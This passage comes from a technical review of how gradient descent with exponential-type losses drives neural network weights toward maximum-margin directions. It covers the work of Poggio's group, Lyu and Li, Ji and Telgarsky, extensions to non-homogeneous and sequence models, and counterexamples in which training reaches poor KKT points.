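dV_k/dt = (1/ρ_k) S_k dW_k/dt, where S_k = I − V_k V_kᵀ

The matrix S_k is a projection that removes the part of a vector along V_k, which has already been used to lengthen the layer, and keeps the part perpendicular to V_k. Moving perpendicular to V_k doesn't change its length, so V_k stays at length 1 even though the training procedure doesn't enforce this.

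Suppose a layer has weights (3, 4), so its norm is 5 and its direction is (0.6, 0.8). If gradient flow moves the weights with velocity (1, 0), the norm grows at a rate of 0.6. Subtracting 0.6 times the direction from the velocity leaves (0.64, −0.48), and dividing by the norm gives the rate at which the direction changes, (0.128, −0.096).

With the exponential loss, the two equations become

dρ_k/dt = (ρ/ρ_k) Σ e^(−ρf̃) f̃

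dV_k/dt = (ρ/ρ_k²) Σ e^(−ρf̃) (∂f̃/∂V_k − V_k f̃)

where the sums run over the training examples. The last term uses Euler's identity for a single layer, V_k · ∂f̃/∂V_k = f̃. Once the network classifies every training example correctly, all the f̃ are positive and every norm grows.

The first equation also implies that ρ_k² grows at the same rate in every layer, because multiplying by 2ρ_k cancels the only part that depends on k. Layers that start with equal norms therefore keep equal norms, and any initial difference between their squared norms stays constant as the norms grow. With equal norms and a single training example, *Theory IIIb* calculates that the product ρ grows slightly faster than the log t of a linear classifier, and that each layer's norm grows more slowly.

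### The comparison with constrained training

To impose a norm constraint openly, one can treat ρ_k and V_k as separate variables and minimise the loss subject to ‖V_k‖ = 1. Let G_k be the negative gradient of the loss with respect to W_k, which is the velocity of W_k under plain gradient flow. By the chain rule, the negative gradient with respect to V_k is ρ_k G_k. Following it directly would change the length of V_k, so one first projects it with S_k. The two procedures then compare as follows:

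constrained: dV_k/dt = ρ_k S_k G_k

plain: dV_k/dt = (1/ρ_k) S_k G_k

Both versions have the same equation for the norm. The constrained version is equivalent to weight normalisation, a common technique that trains the length and direction of the weights as separate parameters. In the example above, the constrained version would turn the direction 25 times as fast, because the two speeds differ by a factor of ρ_k².

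Since ρ_k is positive, V_k stops changing under the same condition in both versions, S_k G_k = 0. The gradient then points along the weights, and further training only lengthens them. S_k G_k = 0 is also the first-order condition for minimising the loss over directions with the norms held fixed. Poggio and colleagues conclude that plain gradient descent contains a hidden norm constraint and so controls the network's complexity without an explicit penalty. They point out that the match holds only for the Euclidean norm, because gradient descent is steepest descent with respect to that norm. A constraint on another norm would give a different result.

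The factor ρ_k² can still make the two procedures follow different paths, as Banburski and colleagues show in a plot of a linear example with two weights and two training points. It should also affect speed. For a linear classifier with one training example, they calculate that the error in the direction falls like t^(−½ log t) under weight normalisation and like 1/log t under plain gradient descent. A simulation with one example from Iris, a small dataset of flower measurements, matched these rates. With all the training examples, however, 1/log t was the better fit for weight normalisation as well.

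So far, the argument does not depend on the loss. The projection comes from a change of coordinates and appears in the same form under the square loss. What differs is G_k. Under the square loss, G_k is zero at every exact fit, so every exact fit is a resting point, whatever its norm. Under the exponential loss, Euler's identity gives

W_k · G_k = Σ e^(−ρf̃) ρf̃

which is positive once the network has separated the data. The gradient therefore never vanishes at finite weights, and a direction can rest only where the gradient is parallel to it. The loss function gets its credit from this step.

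### From a resting direction to a maximum margin

For each fixed ρ, consider the unit direction that minimises Σ e^(−ρf̃). As ρ goes to infinity, this minimiser becomes a maximum-margin solution, because the example with the smallest f̃ dominates the sum. Banburski and colleagues note that the proof by Rosset and colleagues for linear classifiers carries over to homogeneous networks. This theorem concerns the global minimiser at each ρ and does not establish that gradient descent finds it.

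In actual training, ρ and the directions change together. The equation for V_k contains the factor e^(−ρf̃), which goes to zero as the norms grow, so the direction slows down whether or not it is near a stationary point. Slowing down also does not imply convergence. An angle that changes at the rate 1/t turns ever more slowly, but its total change grows like log t, without limit. *Theory IIIb* inferred convergence from the form of these equations. The later papers are more careful. Banburski and colleagues state their theorem for the case in which the weights converge, and Poggio and colleagues analyse the flow at fixed ρ and describe its stationary points with the proviso "if they exist".

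A stationary point is also not necessarily a maximum. The introduction to the 2020 paper states that the stationary points satisfy necessary and sufficient conditions for a minimum of the loss, but the derivation establishes only the necessary condition, and the text then describes these points as "likely" to be local minima. The theorem that Lyu and Li proved rigorously in 2019 covers only KKT points, which need not be even local optima.

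Even a true local maximum of the margin need not be the best one. A linear classifier has a single maximum-margin direction, but Poggio and colleagues expect a deep network to have many, and the path of training determines which it approaches. They say these maxima will generally differ in test performance, and that finding what leads to the best of them is an important open problem. Banburski and colleagues saw this dependence in experiments, where larger initial weights typically led to a larger final norm and a larger test error. They contrasted this with the linear case, in which the starting point doesn't matter.

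### From a small norm to a low test error

For a homogeneous network, maximising the margin is equivalent to minimising the norm. The equivalence also holds for local solutions, so a locally maximum margin gives only a locally minimum norm.

Poggio and colleagues then appeal to stability. A training procedure is stable if removing or replacing one training example hardly changes the predictions, and stable procedures have a small gap between training and test error. They write that a minimum norm implies the best uniform stability and "thus suggests minimum expected error". They call the hidden constraint an important prerequisite for a full explanation. The precedents they cite for combining an exact fit with a low test error come from kernel regression, where the model is linear in its weights. The abstract of *Theoretical issues in deep networks*, a review from the same year (Poggio, Banburski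 and Liao, 2020), goes much further and concludes that gradient descent in deep networks minimises the expected error. That cannot be right as it stands, because if there are many margin maximisers with different test errors, they cannot all have the lowest error.

*Theory III* takes a different route from margin to test error, through a bound of the form

test error ≤ training loss + b · R/η + a term that shrinks with more data

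Here η is the margin, b is a constant, and R is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the networks in a class can match random labels. Factoring the norms out of the network takes the same factor ρ out of both R and η, so their ratio depends only on the normalised network. A larger normalised margin therefore lowers the bound, but not necessarily the error, which may be far below the bound.

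The group's own work shows that a minimum-norm solution can overfit. In *Theory IIIb* the group fitted polynomials to 76 points on a sine curve using the square loss and increased the number of terms from 1 to 300. When there were more terms than points, they took the minimum-norm solution, which eventually overfitted. *Theory III* says in a footnote that with noisy data, a regularised solution that does not fit exactly may do better than the minimum-norm one.

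### The experiments on CIFAR-10

The main experiments in *Theory IIIb* used a five-layer convolutional network trained with cross-entropy loss, without weight decay or data augmentation. The basic version had 16 channels in each hidden layer and about 10,000 weights, and it trained for 70 epochs.

One experiment varied the number of training images and used either true or random labels. In both cases, the gap between training and test error appeared to close as the number of images grew. With random labels, the test error stays at the level of guessing, so the gap can close only if the training error rises, which happens when there are too many images for the network to memorise. This is the classical regime of more data than weights, so the random-label result does little to explain why networks with more weights than data generalise.

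Poggio and colleagues repeated the random-label experiment in 2020, but measured the cross-entropy of the normalised network, in which each layer's weights are divided by their norm. The gap between training and test loss again tended to zero as the amount of data grew, though "very slowly". Normalising tends to make all the outputs small, which shrinks differences in the loss, so a small gap is weak evidence about classification.

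In a related but more informative experiment in *Theory III*, Banburski and colleagues trained several three-layer convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 from different starting points. All of them reached zero training error, but their test errors differed. After normalisation, the networks with higher training loss also had higher test loss, and a plot of test loss against training loss lay close to a line of slope 1. A network trained on random labels also reached zero training error, but its normalised loss was high on both training and test images. The normalised training loss therefore distinguished between networks with the same training error, as the theory suggests it should.

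To test the effect of width, the group added neurons to the five-layer network until it had far more weights than training images. The test error did not rise, but the cross-entropy on the test images rose somewhat. They attributed this difference to the margin.

This result is consistent with the theory but does not show that the loss is the cause, because all the networks in the comparison used cross-entropy. They also used batch normalisation, which explicitly enforces a norm constraint according to the group's own analysis, so the experiment could not show that plain gradient descent imposes a hidden one.

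In another experiment, the group trained a five-layer network until it made no training errors, which took about 1,800 epochs, and then added random noise to all its weights every 100 epochs. The training loss recovered each time, but the norm of the weights and the test loss kept rising, and continued training under cross-entropy did not reverse this within the time allowed. Solutions that fit the training data equally well can therefore differ in norm and in test loss.

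### The 2020 conjecture on the square loss

After describing the mechanism for exponential-type losses, Poggio and colleagues looked for one for the square loss but found none that was similarly robust. They therefore conjectured that the square loss, unlike exponential-type losses, does not lead deep networks to minimum-norm solutions. They limited the conjecture to networks with more than two layers that do not reduce to kernel methods, and it does not address test error.

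A network with one hidden unit, incoming weight a and outgoing weight b, is smaller than the conjecture requires but illustrates the intuition. It has one training example, x = 1 with label +1, and starts from a = 2 and b = 0.4. Under gradient flow, a² − b² stays at 3.84 for any loss, because the squared norms of the two layers change at the same rate.

| Stage | a | b | Output | Normalised margin |
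|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.192 |
| Square loss, end of training | 2.02 | 0.49 | 1 | 0.231 |
| Exponential loss, when b reaches 3 | 3.58 | 3 | 10.75 | 0.492 |
| Minimum-norm solution | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

Under the square loss, training stops when the output reaches 1, and the weights keep most of their initial imbalance. Under the exponential loss, the weights continue to grow, so the fixed difference matters less and less and their direction approaches that of the minimum-norm solution. All four networks in the table still classify every input identically. In a network with many hidden units, changing the direction of the weights can change the predictions, but a smaller norm alone does not guarantee that the predictions will change.

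The conjecture concerns unmodified gradient descent. Banburski and colleagues describe a version that shrinks the weights slightly at each step, by an amount that fades to zero as training goes on. They argue that a deep network trained this way with the square loss converges to a solution whose norm is at least locally the smallest.

### How much credit the group gave to the loss

The group did not claim that the loss function, rather than the architecture, makes deep networks generalise, and what they said about architecture was close to the opposite. Their papers can easily be read that way because the derivation applies to any ReLU network without inner biases, whatever its width or depth, and the conjecture implies that changing the loss alone would remove the effect.

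*Theory IIIb* argues that the exponential-type loss is why test error does not rise when a network has more weights than it needs. It says it "does NOT explain why such test error is low", and conjectures that much of the answer lies in the architecture. Deep convolutional networks can represent functions built up from small local pieces without the enormous number of units that a shallow network may need. The 2020 review makes the same distinction and adds that this advantage does not require the filters to share weights across the image. A large role for architecture is consistent with the 35-point spread in test accuracy between the architectures that Zhang and colleagues compared.

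The loss is only partly responsible even for the absence of overfitting. Poggio and colleagues describe the regularisation as "originating in the GD technique used for optimization", so in their account the loss and gradient descent work together. The norms factor out only because the network is homogeneous, which is a property of the architecture. *Theory III* attributes good generalisation "at least in part" to the hidden constraint, and lists weight decay, altered copies of the training images and the high dimension of the data as other possible influences. Its theory assumes densely connected layers, although the CIFAR-10 experiments used convolutional ones.

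Still, the conjecture suggested a direct comparison, since one can train the same network with an exponential-type loss or the square loss. The group later studied the square loss in *Dynamics in Deep Classifiers Trained with the Square Loss*, after other researchers' experiments had renewed interest in using it for classification.

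## From 2019: the proof for homogeneous networks and its extension beyond them

The MIT group's argument did not prove that the margin grows while the norm and direction of the weights change together, or that the direction converges. Lyu and Li proved the first in 2019 by finding a quantity that tracks the normalised margin and never decreases. A proof that the direction converges followed a year later, and much of the work since has dealt with networks that are not homogeneous.

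### What the theorem assumes

The theorem for gradient flow rests on four assumptions:

- for any fixed input, the output changes at a bounded rate near every setting of the weights and obeys the chain rule along the training path, which is true of almost every network in use, including ReLU networks;
- the network is homogeneous of order L;
- the loss on each example is e^(−u), where u is its margin;
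- at some moment in training, the total loss is below 1.

The last assumption guarantees that the network classifies every training example correctly, because a misclassified example has a margin of zero or less and so a loss of at least 1 on its own. However, a network can classify every example correctly without meeting the assumption. If it does so on 50,000 examples, each with a margin of 1, its total loss is about 18,400. If all the margins are equal, they must exceed 10.8 before the theorem applies. The theorem therefore covers a stage of training some way past the point where the network reaches 100% accuracy, and it does not show that training gets there. For the logistic loss and cross-entropy, the threshold is log 2 instead of 1.

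### The smoothed margin

The normalised margin is awkward to follow during training. It depends on whichever example has the smallest margin, which can change from one moment to the next, and it sometimes falls. Lyu and Li replace it with

smoothed margin = log(1/Loss) / ‖θ‖^L

where Loss is the total over the n training examples. The largest term in that total is e raised to minus the smallest margin, and there are n terms. It follows that log(1/Loss) is at most the smallest margin and at least the smallest margin minus log n. The smoothed margin is therefore never above the normalised margin, and never below it by more than (log n)/‖θ‖^L. This gap closes as the weights grow.

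The two-point linear example shows why the replacement helps. Its margins are 2w₁ and w₂, so its maximum-margin direction is (1, 2). Suppose training starts at the weights (1, 2). Both examples have a margin of 2 and count equally in the gradient, so the weights first move along (2, 1), away from that direction.

| Time t | Normalised margin | Smoothed margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.894 | 0.584 |
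| 10 | 0.829 | 0.738 |
| 100 | 0.841 | 0.799 |
| 10,000 | 0.867 | 0.846 |

The normalised margin drops before it recovers, while the smoothed margin rises throughout.

### Why the smoothed margin never decreases

Write r for the norm ‖θ‖ and v for the weight direction θ/r. Then

log(smoothed margin) = log log(1/Loss) − L log r

Training raises the first term by lowering the loss and raises the second, L log r, by increasing the weight norm r. The proof shows that the first term always grows at least as fast as the second.

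1. Under gradient flow, the loss falls at a rate equal to the squared speed of the weights. Their motion has two perpendicular parts, lengthening at speed dr/dt and turning at speed r‖dv/dt‖. By Pythagoras' theorem, −dLoss/dt = (dr/dt)² + r²‖dv/dt‖².

2. Euler's identity gives the rate of lengthening: r dr/dt = L Σ e^(−u) u.

3. The exponential loss puts a floor under this rate. Each factor e^(−u) is the loss on that example, so the factors add up to the total loss. Every margin u is at least log(1/Loss). Hence r dr/dt ≥ L · Loss · log(1/Loss), which is positive once the total loss is below 1.

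4. By the chain rule, log log(1/Loss) grows at the rate (−dLoss/dt) / (Loss · log(1/Loss)). By step 3, this is at least L(−dLoss/dt) / (r dr/dt). Substituting step 1 turns this lower bound into L(dr/dt)/r + L r‖dv/dt‖²/(dr/dt).

The first part of that last expression is exactly the growth rate of L log r. Subtracting it leaves

d/dt log(smoothed margin) ≥ L r‖dv/dt‖² / (dr/dt) ≥ 0

The smoothed margin does not fall when the weights grow without changing direction, and it rises whenever their direction changes. The proof's only assumptions about the architecture are homogeneity and the regularity condition, so it covers both convolutional and fully connected networks.

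The proof uses the exponential form of the loss in step 3 and, more importantly, in comparing the smoothed margin with the real one. For a polynomial-tailed loss u^(−b), the same steps work with Loss^(−1/b) in place of log(1/Loss), so training still steadily increases a smoothed margin. However, this smoothed margin does not approach the normalised margin as the weights grow. If all n margins are equal, it stays smaller by a factor of n^(1/b). In the two-point example with loss 1/u, it is largest in the direction (1, 1.26), where training was found to settle.

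For other exponential-type losses, Lyu and Li replace log(1/Loss) with the inverse of the loss function, which extends the result to the logistic loss and, with the multiclass definition of the margin, to cross-entropy. They also prove a version for gradient descent with small steps, but it requires the network's output to be twice differentiable in the weights. This excludes ReLU networks but allows networks with an activation such as z².

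### Where the direction can end up, and how fast the weights grow

The smoothed margin cannot exceed the largest normalised margin that any direction achieves, so it converges. Lyu and Li use this to show that training leads to KKT points of the maximum-margin problem, which is to minimise ½‖θ‖² subject to u ≥ 1 for every training example. The KKT conditions are those of the linear SVM with the gradient ∇u in place of the label-adjusted input, so θ = Σ α∇u.

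To show why training leads there, the proof measures time by log r instead of t. By the inequality above, log(smoothed margin) then grows at a rate of at least L times the square of the turning speed. Since the smoothed margin is bounded while log r grows without limit, there must be moments when the direction hardly turns. At those moments, the velocity of the weights is almost parallel to the weights. The velocity is also a positive combination of the gradients ∇u, and because of the factors e^(−u), almost all of it comes from the examples with the smallest margins. After rescaling, these two properties are nearly the KKT conditions. With further work, the proof shows that every limit point of the direction, meaning every direction to which training returns arbitrarily closely at arbitrarily late times, is the direction of an exact KKT point.

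Convergence to a KKT point does not establish that a deep network has the largest margin. For smooth networks, the limit also solves an SVM problem whose features are the gradients of the output at that limit, but one must know the limit to write down these features.

The theorem also gives exact orders of growth. Late in training, turning contributes little, so the loss falls at a rate of about (dr/dt)². The smallest margin is close to log(1/Loss) and proportional to r^L. Combining these with step 3 gives an equation for the loss alone, whose solution is

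Loss ~ 1 / (t (log t)^(2 − 2/L)) and ‖θ‖ ~ (log t)^(1/L)

For L = 1 these are the rates for linear models, 1/t for the loss and log t for the norm. In deeper networks the norm grows much more slowly. With five layers, log t must increase by a factor of 32 for the norm to double. For gradient descent, t is the sum of the step sizes, so larger steps speed up the process.

### The experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10

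Lyu and Li used stochastic gradient descent to train two versions of a four-layer convolutional network on MNIST, one with biases and one with biases only in the first layer, which keeps it homogeneous. They normalised the margin by dividing it by the product of the layers' norms, and a similar theorem holds for this version of the margin. With a constant step size of 0.01, both networks fitted the training set after about 100 epochs (passes through the data). The margin then increased slowly, reaching only about 0.00018 after 10,000 epochs.

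To speed this up, they made the step size inversely proportional to the current loss, a variant of the method used earlier for linear classifiers. After each epoch in which the loss fell, a search procedure made the steps about 15% larger. Otherwise, it repeated the epoch with smaller steps. Training fitted the data in about 20 epochs, and after 10,000 epochs the margin was about 0.0012, nearly seven times as large as with constant steps. The table shows the homogeneous network's progress during this faster training.

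| Epochs | Training loss | Normalised margin | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 38 | 10^(−10) | 0.000057 | 99.3% |
| 75 | 10^(−15) | 0.000095 | 99.3% |
| 107 | 10^(−20) | 0.000130 | 99.3% |
| 935 | 10^(−120) | 0.000461 | 99.2% |
| 10,000 | 10^(−882) | 0.001180 | 99.1% |

The final loss is far too small for ordinary 64-bit arithmetic, so the researchers had to rewrite the calculation to track its logarithm. Even at that loss, the margin had not levelled off. It more than doubled between epochs 935 and 10,000, so it was still some distance from the limit the theorem describes.

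The margin grew about twentyfold across the table, while test accuracy fell by 0.2 percentage points. On CIFAR-10, the margin of a version of the 16-layer VGG network also kept rising, with and without biases, and test accuracy changed only slightly. Lyu and Li describe this as an interesting gap between the bounds on test error and the error itself.

They did find a benefit in robustness, measured as the size of the smallest change to an image that makes the network misclassify it. Dividing the normalised margin by a measure of how fast the output can change with the input gives a lower bound on this size. Networks trained for longer withstood larger changes to both training and test images, although the last 9,000 epochs added little.

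The experiments support the theorem in a setting it does not strictly cover. The ReLU networks were trained on random batches with finite steps, whereas the proof for such networks concerns gradient flow on the full dataset. The increase also occurred in networks with biases, which suggested that the assumption of homogeneity was stronger than necessary.

### Proving that the direction converges

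Nacson, Gunasekar and colleagues (2019) had reached a similar conclusion a few weeks earlier in *Lexicographic and Depth-Sensitive Margins in Homogeneous and Non-Homogeneous Deep Models*, but from much stronger assumptions. They study gradient descent on smooth homogeneous models and assume that the loss goes to zero, the weight direction converges, and the relative sizes of the losses on different examples converge. They also assume that the gradients of the margins at the support vectors are linearly independent. Under these conditions, the limiting direction is a first-order stationary point of the maximum-margin problem. Lyu and Li assume only that the loss is sufficiently low at some point in training, and they derive the other conditions or do without them.

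Neither result shows that the direction converges. Lyu and Li give an example of a smooth homogeneous function, adapted from a surface shaped like a Mexican hat, on which gradient flow circles forever. Every limit point of the direction is a KKT point, but the direction never converges to any of them.

Their inequality allows this because it bounds the integral of the squared turning speed, not the integral of the speed itself. A direction that turns at speed 1/s, where s = log r, satisfies the bound but never settles. The same difficulty arises in *Theory IIIb*.

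Ji and Telgarsky (2020), in *Directional convergence and alignment in deep learning*, removed the difficulty by also assuming that the network is definable. Roughly, a definable network is built in finitely many steps from well-behaved functions such as polynomials and the exponential, without the endless oscillation of the Mexican-hat example. Fully connected, convolutional, ReLU and max-pooling layers qualify. For gradient flow with the exponential or logistic loss, starting from the same low-loss condition, they proved that the path traced by the weight direction has finite length. The direction therefore converges, and so does the normalised margin of every training example.

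The proof bounds the distance the direction has left to travel by a function of the gap between the smoothed margin and its limit. This gap is finite, so the remaining distance is too. Inequalities of this kind already existed for definable functions, but they excluded either the kinks of a ReLU or the exponential in the loss, so Ji and Telgarsky had to rebuild much of the theory to allow both.

Their second result is that the negative gradient of the loss converges to the same direction as the weights, provided the gradients of the outputs vary continuously with the weights. This condition rules out ReLUs but allows squared ReLUs. For deep linear networks, the result implies that the product of the weight matrices tends to the linear maximum-margin direction and that each matrix tends to rank one. *Gradient descent aligns the layers of deep linear networks* (Ji and Telgarsky, 2018) had proved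 a version of this under a condition on the support vectors, which the new proof does not need.

To illustrate convergence, Ji and Telgarsky plotted the normalised margins of all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images as training drove the loss down. The curves flattened out in an AlexNet without biases, which the theorem covers except for the use of random batches in training. The curves also flattened out in an unmodified DenseNet, which has biases and many connections that skip layers. The theorem does not cover DenseNet, and Ji and Telgarsky called this a tantalising open problem.

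In a smaller example with two-dimensional data and 10,000 hidden units, the boundary between the classes kept changing well after the network had classified every training point correctly. The classifier can therefore still change after the training error reaches zero, even though the direction converges.

### From gradient flow to random batches

*The late-stage training dynamics of (stochastic) subgradient descent on homogeneous neural networks* (Schechtman and Schreuder, 2025) extended the KKT result to training in finite steps on random batches, which is how practitioners train ReLU networks. The extension covers the exponential and logistic losses with a constant step size. It also allows for automatic differentiation, which at a kink may return a gradient that lies outside the generalised gradient used in the earlier proofs.

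Stochastic gradient descent with a constant step size usually fails to converge because the noise persists. Here the noise fades even though the step size stays constant. Each update is the step size times the gradient, and the gradient shrinks with the loss. The norm of the weights also grows, so an update of a given size turns them by a smaller angle. The effective step for the direction of the weights therefore shrinks to zero, but slowly enough that the direction can still move as far as necessary while the random errors average out. The direction ends up approximately following the steepest ascent of the normalised margin.

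Schechtman and Schreuder conclude that the normalised margin converges to a positive value and that the direction comes arbitrarily close to the set of KKT points, though they do not show that it converges to one of them. Their result holds for any step size, but it needs the stronger assumption that, from some point on, the normalised margin stays above a fixed positive number. Under gradient flow, reaching a low loss once guarantees this, because the smoothed margin cannot fall afterwards. With random batches and non-differentiable points, a bad step could in principle undo the separation of the data, and nobody has a general proof that it will not.

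### When parts of a network scale at different rates

The 2019 paper by Nacson and colleagues contains an early result on models that mix terms of different orders, as networks with biases or residual connections do. It considers an ensemble that sums the outputs of several homogeneous networks with separate weights and different depths. To produce a large output γ, a network of order L needs a squared norm proportional to γ^(2/L). For an output of a million, this is about a million for a two-layer network but only 10,000 for a three-layer one. The lowest-loss weights of a given large norm therefore rely on the deeper networks. If the deeper networks can separate the data by themselves, those weights leave the shallowest network unused.

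This prediction is surprising because deeper networks are usually harder to train. However, it concerns the best weights at each norm and does not establish that gradient descent finds them.

Kunin and colleagues analysed gradient flow itself. In their quasi-homogeneous networks, multiplying every parameter θ by c^λ, with its own scaling rate λ, multiplies the output by c. The modified Euler identity is

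Σ λθ ∂f/∂θ = f

where the sum runs over the parameters. In the two-layer network f = w₂σ(w₁x + b₁) + b₂, the output bias b₂ has λ = 1 and the other three parameters have λ = 1/2. When the output grows a millionfold, b₂ must grow a millionfold too, while the others grow only a thousandfold.

With this identity and a suitably modified norm, most of the proof by Lyu and Li carries over. Kunin and colleagues assume in addition that the suitably rescaled parameters converge, and that the network cannot separate the data without the parameters whose λ is largest. Training then leads to a KKT point of a lopsided problem:

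minimise ½ Σ λθ², summed only over the parameters with the largest λ, subject to u ≥ 1 for every training example

The fastest-growing parameters dominate the norm, so training keeps only those parameters small relative to the margin. The implicit bias can therefore leave most of a network's weights unconstrained. In the two-layer example, it would constrain only the output bias. In ResNet-18, a standard image network with normalisation layers, it would constrain only the weights and biases of the last layer.

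A constraint of this kind can make a classifier worse. The researchers took two balls of points centred at μ and −μ, where μ has length 1, and separated them with a linear classifier. In one version, each coefficient was a single weight. In the other, the first coefficient was a single weight and each of the others was a product of several weights, so only the first counted in the limiting problem. Both versions can express the same classifiers. If the part of μ outside the first coordinate has length 0.5 and the balls have radius 0.51, their formulas put the first classifier's boundary 0.49 from the nearest ball and the second's only 0.15 away. As the radius shrinks towards 0.5, the second distance goes to zero.

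At a radius below 0.5, the balls can be separated without the first coordinate, and the theorem does not apply. In simulations of this case, the network discarded the first coefficient, much as the ensemble discards its shallowest member, and began to minimise the next-fastest-growing parameters. Kunin and colleagues conjecture that this cascade is general.

They also used the theorem to explain neural collapse, a pattern observed in networks trained well past zero training error. The last hidden layer maps all images of one class to nearly the same point, and the points for different classes are equally far apart. For a sufficiently expressive network with normalisation before its last layer, every global optimum of the limiting problem has this form, but training is only guaranteed to reach a KKT point, which might not have it.

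### Networks that are nearly homogeneous

Quasi-homogeneity still requires an exact scaling rule, which networks with smooth activations such as GELU do not satisfy. Cai and colleagues allow limited deviations from the rule. They call a network near-homogeneous of order M if the error in Euler's identity, ⟨θ, ∇f⟩ − Mf, grows no faster than ‖θ‖^(M−1), with matching limits on the size of the output and its gradient. The output can grow like ‖θ‖^M, so the error becomes small relative to it as the weights grow.

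The definition covers biases, residual connections and most common activations. Simple rules give the order of a network from the orders of its layers. VGG networks qualify, as do ResNet and DenseNet without batch normalisation. The definition excludes normalisation layers and the softmax function in standard attention, because their outputs stay bounded however much one scales their inputs.

The smoothed margin needs a correction for the error:

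modified margin = (log(1/Loss) − p(‖θ‖)) / ‖θ‖^M

where Loss is again the total and p is a polynomial of degree at most M − 1 that depends on the size of the error. Training must at some point bring the total loss below e^(−p(‖θ‖)). For a homogeneous network p is zero, and this is the old condition that the loss be below 1. From that moment on, the modified margin increases under gradient flow, the loss and the norm follow the same rates as before with M in place of L, and the weight direction converges. This answers the question that Ji and Telgarsky had left open, at least for DenseNet without its normalisation layers.

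To say where the direction converges, Cai and colleagues define the homogenised network, which keeps only the terms of the highest order:

f_H(θ; x) = limit of f(cθ; x) / c^M as c → ∞

If the original network is continuously differentiable in its weights, with gradients that behave regularly as the weights grow, the limiting direction satisfies the KKT conditions of the maximum-margin problem for f_H. ReLU networks are not continuously differentiable, so this result does not cover them, although the results on the margin and on convergence do. For networks that are twice differentiable, all the conclusions extend to gradient descent with any fixed step size, provided the loss first becomes small enough relative to the step size.

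The homogenised network can differ considerably from the one being trained. In the two-layer example it is w₂σ(w₁x + b₁), without the output bias. Homogenisation also removes a residual connection that adds an unweighted input to a weighted branch, because the branch becomes much larger than the input as the weights grow.

This result differs from that of Kunin and colleagues, for whom the output bias was the only parameter that mattered, because the two theorems apply to different datasets. Kunin and colleagues' theorem requires data that the network cannot separate without the output bias, whereas the low-loss condition of Cai and colleagues implies that the highest-order terms already classify every training example correctly. When the output bias is unnecessary, it becomes negligible relative to the other parameters and their ordinary norm matters instead, as the cascade conjecture predicts.

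### Sequence models, where each example has its own order

Some simple models fit their data but never meet the low-loss condition, as Katzhendler, Yehudai and Vardi (2026) found in *Implicit Bias in State Space Models and Linear Autoregressive Training*. They study models that apply the same weights repeatedly to a sequence. A linear state space model updates a hidden state h at each step by h ← Ah + Bx, and its output is the inner product of the final state with a vector C. For a sequence of l numbers, the first number's coefficient in the output is CᵀA^(l−1)B, a polynomial of degree l + 1 in the weights. Linear autoregressive models, which feed their own predictions back in as inputs, produce similar polynomials.

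Such a polynomial can grow more slowly during training than its degree implies. Take p = w₁ + (w₂ − w₃)², which has degree 2. If training moves the weights along (t, t, t), the squared term vanishes and p grows only like t. Katzhendler and colleagues call the exponent of growth along the training path the effective degree, which is 1 here. They construct an autoregressive model with a single training example whose margin has degree 4 but effective degree 1 when training starts from zero. The loss goes to zero, but never fast enough relative to the norm to satisfy the theorem of Cai and colleagues, which for polynomial models in effect requires the two degrees to be equal.

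Examples of different lengths cause a further complication, because each has its own polynomial. Suppose a model multiplies its input by a single weight w at each step, and the input is 1. The output is w after one step and w³ after three. When w = 10, the margins are 10 and 1,000, so under the exponential loss the three-step example has practically no influence on the gradient.

Katzhendler and colleagues prove a precise version of this for gradient descent with the exponential loss and non-increasing step sizes. They assume that the loss goes to zero, the weight direction converges, and every example has a whole-number effective degree. The weights then converge in direction to a KKT point of an optimisation problem that requires a margin of at least 1 for the examples with the lowest effective degree and at least zero for all others. Each example's margin is computed only from the terms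 whose degree equals its effective degree. When extra steps raise the effective degree, the shortest sequences largely determine the classifier.

Experiments with synthetic data and one, three or five autoregressive steps agreed with this. The examples with the lowest effective degree kept their normalised margins well above zero, while the other examples' margins clustered at lower values. The assumptions held in many of the cases tested, but they can fail. The effective degree can depend on where training starts, and on some paths it is a fraction, for which the limiting problem is not defined.

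## From 2020: whether a large margin explains low test error

The theorem for homogeneous networks guarantees only a KKT point of the maximum-margin problem. To explain low test error, one must also show that this point has a large margin compared with other solutions, and that a large margin leads to good predictions. Neither step holds in general, although for some kinds of data researchers have proved one or the other, or avoided the need for both.

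### A KKT point that is not even a local optimum

Vardi, Shamir and Srebro (2021), in *On Margin Maximization in Linear and ReLU Networks*, give an example small enough to check by hand. The network has two inputs, two hidden units and no biases:

f(x) = v₁σ(w₁·x) + v₂σ(w₂·x)

The training set consists of the points (1, ¼) and (−1, ¼), both labelled +1. A hidden unit is active on a point if the input to its ReLU is positive. Suppose that at the start the first unit is active on both points and v₁ is positive, while the second unit is active on neither.

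The second unit then outputs zero on both points, and small changes to its weights don't change that output. Its gradient is therefore zero, so its weights never move, and the first unit has to fit both points alone. If the horizontal part of w₁ is positive, the output is higher on (1, ¼) than on (−1, ¼). The exponential or logistic loss then counts (−1, ¼) more heavily, which pushes the horizontal part back towards zero. The vertical part of w₁ and the outgoing weight v₁ grow without bound, and all the other weights become negligible in comparison.

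The table compares the limit of training, rescaled so that both margins are 1, with two better solutions. All three sets of weights output exactly 1 on both points.

| Solution | w₁ | v₁ | w₂ | v₂ | Squared norm | Normalised margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit of training | (0, 2) | 2 | (0, 0) | 0 | 8 | 0.125 |
| Nearby improvement | (0.05, 1.8) | 2 | (−0.447, 0) | 0.447 | 7.64 | 0.131 |
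| Largest margin | (0.956, 0.239) | 0.985 | (−0.956, 0.239) | 0.985 | 3.88 | 0.258 |

In the second row, the second unit takes over a fifth of the output on (−1, ¼) from the first unit, which can then shrink. Vardi and colleagues show that the same improvement is possible arbitrarily close to the limit of training, so the limit is not a local optimum. The KKT conditions do not detect the improvement because they are first-order. When the second unit's weights are close to zero, its output and its share of the squared norm both depend on products of two small numbers, so neither changes to first order.

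In the best solution, each unit fits one point, and the normalised margin is about twice that of the limit of training. The gap widens as the data become flatter. If we replace ¼ by 0.01, the limit has a squared norm of 200, against 4 for the best solution. Vardi and colleagues note that moving the two points towards opposite directions can make the gap arbitrarily large.

Ordinary random initialisation meets the required starting conditions with a fixed positive probability. For Gaussian weights, this probability is about 0.6% with the original points, counting cases where the two units swap roles. It falls to about 0.001% with the flatter data, so the worst gaps in this construction are also the least likely to occur.

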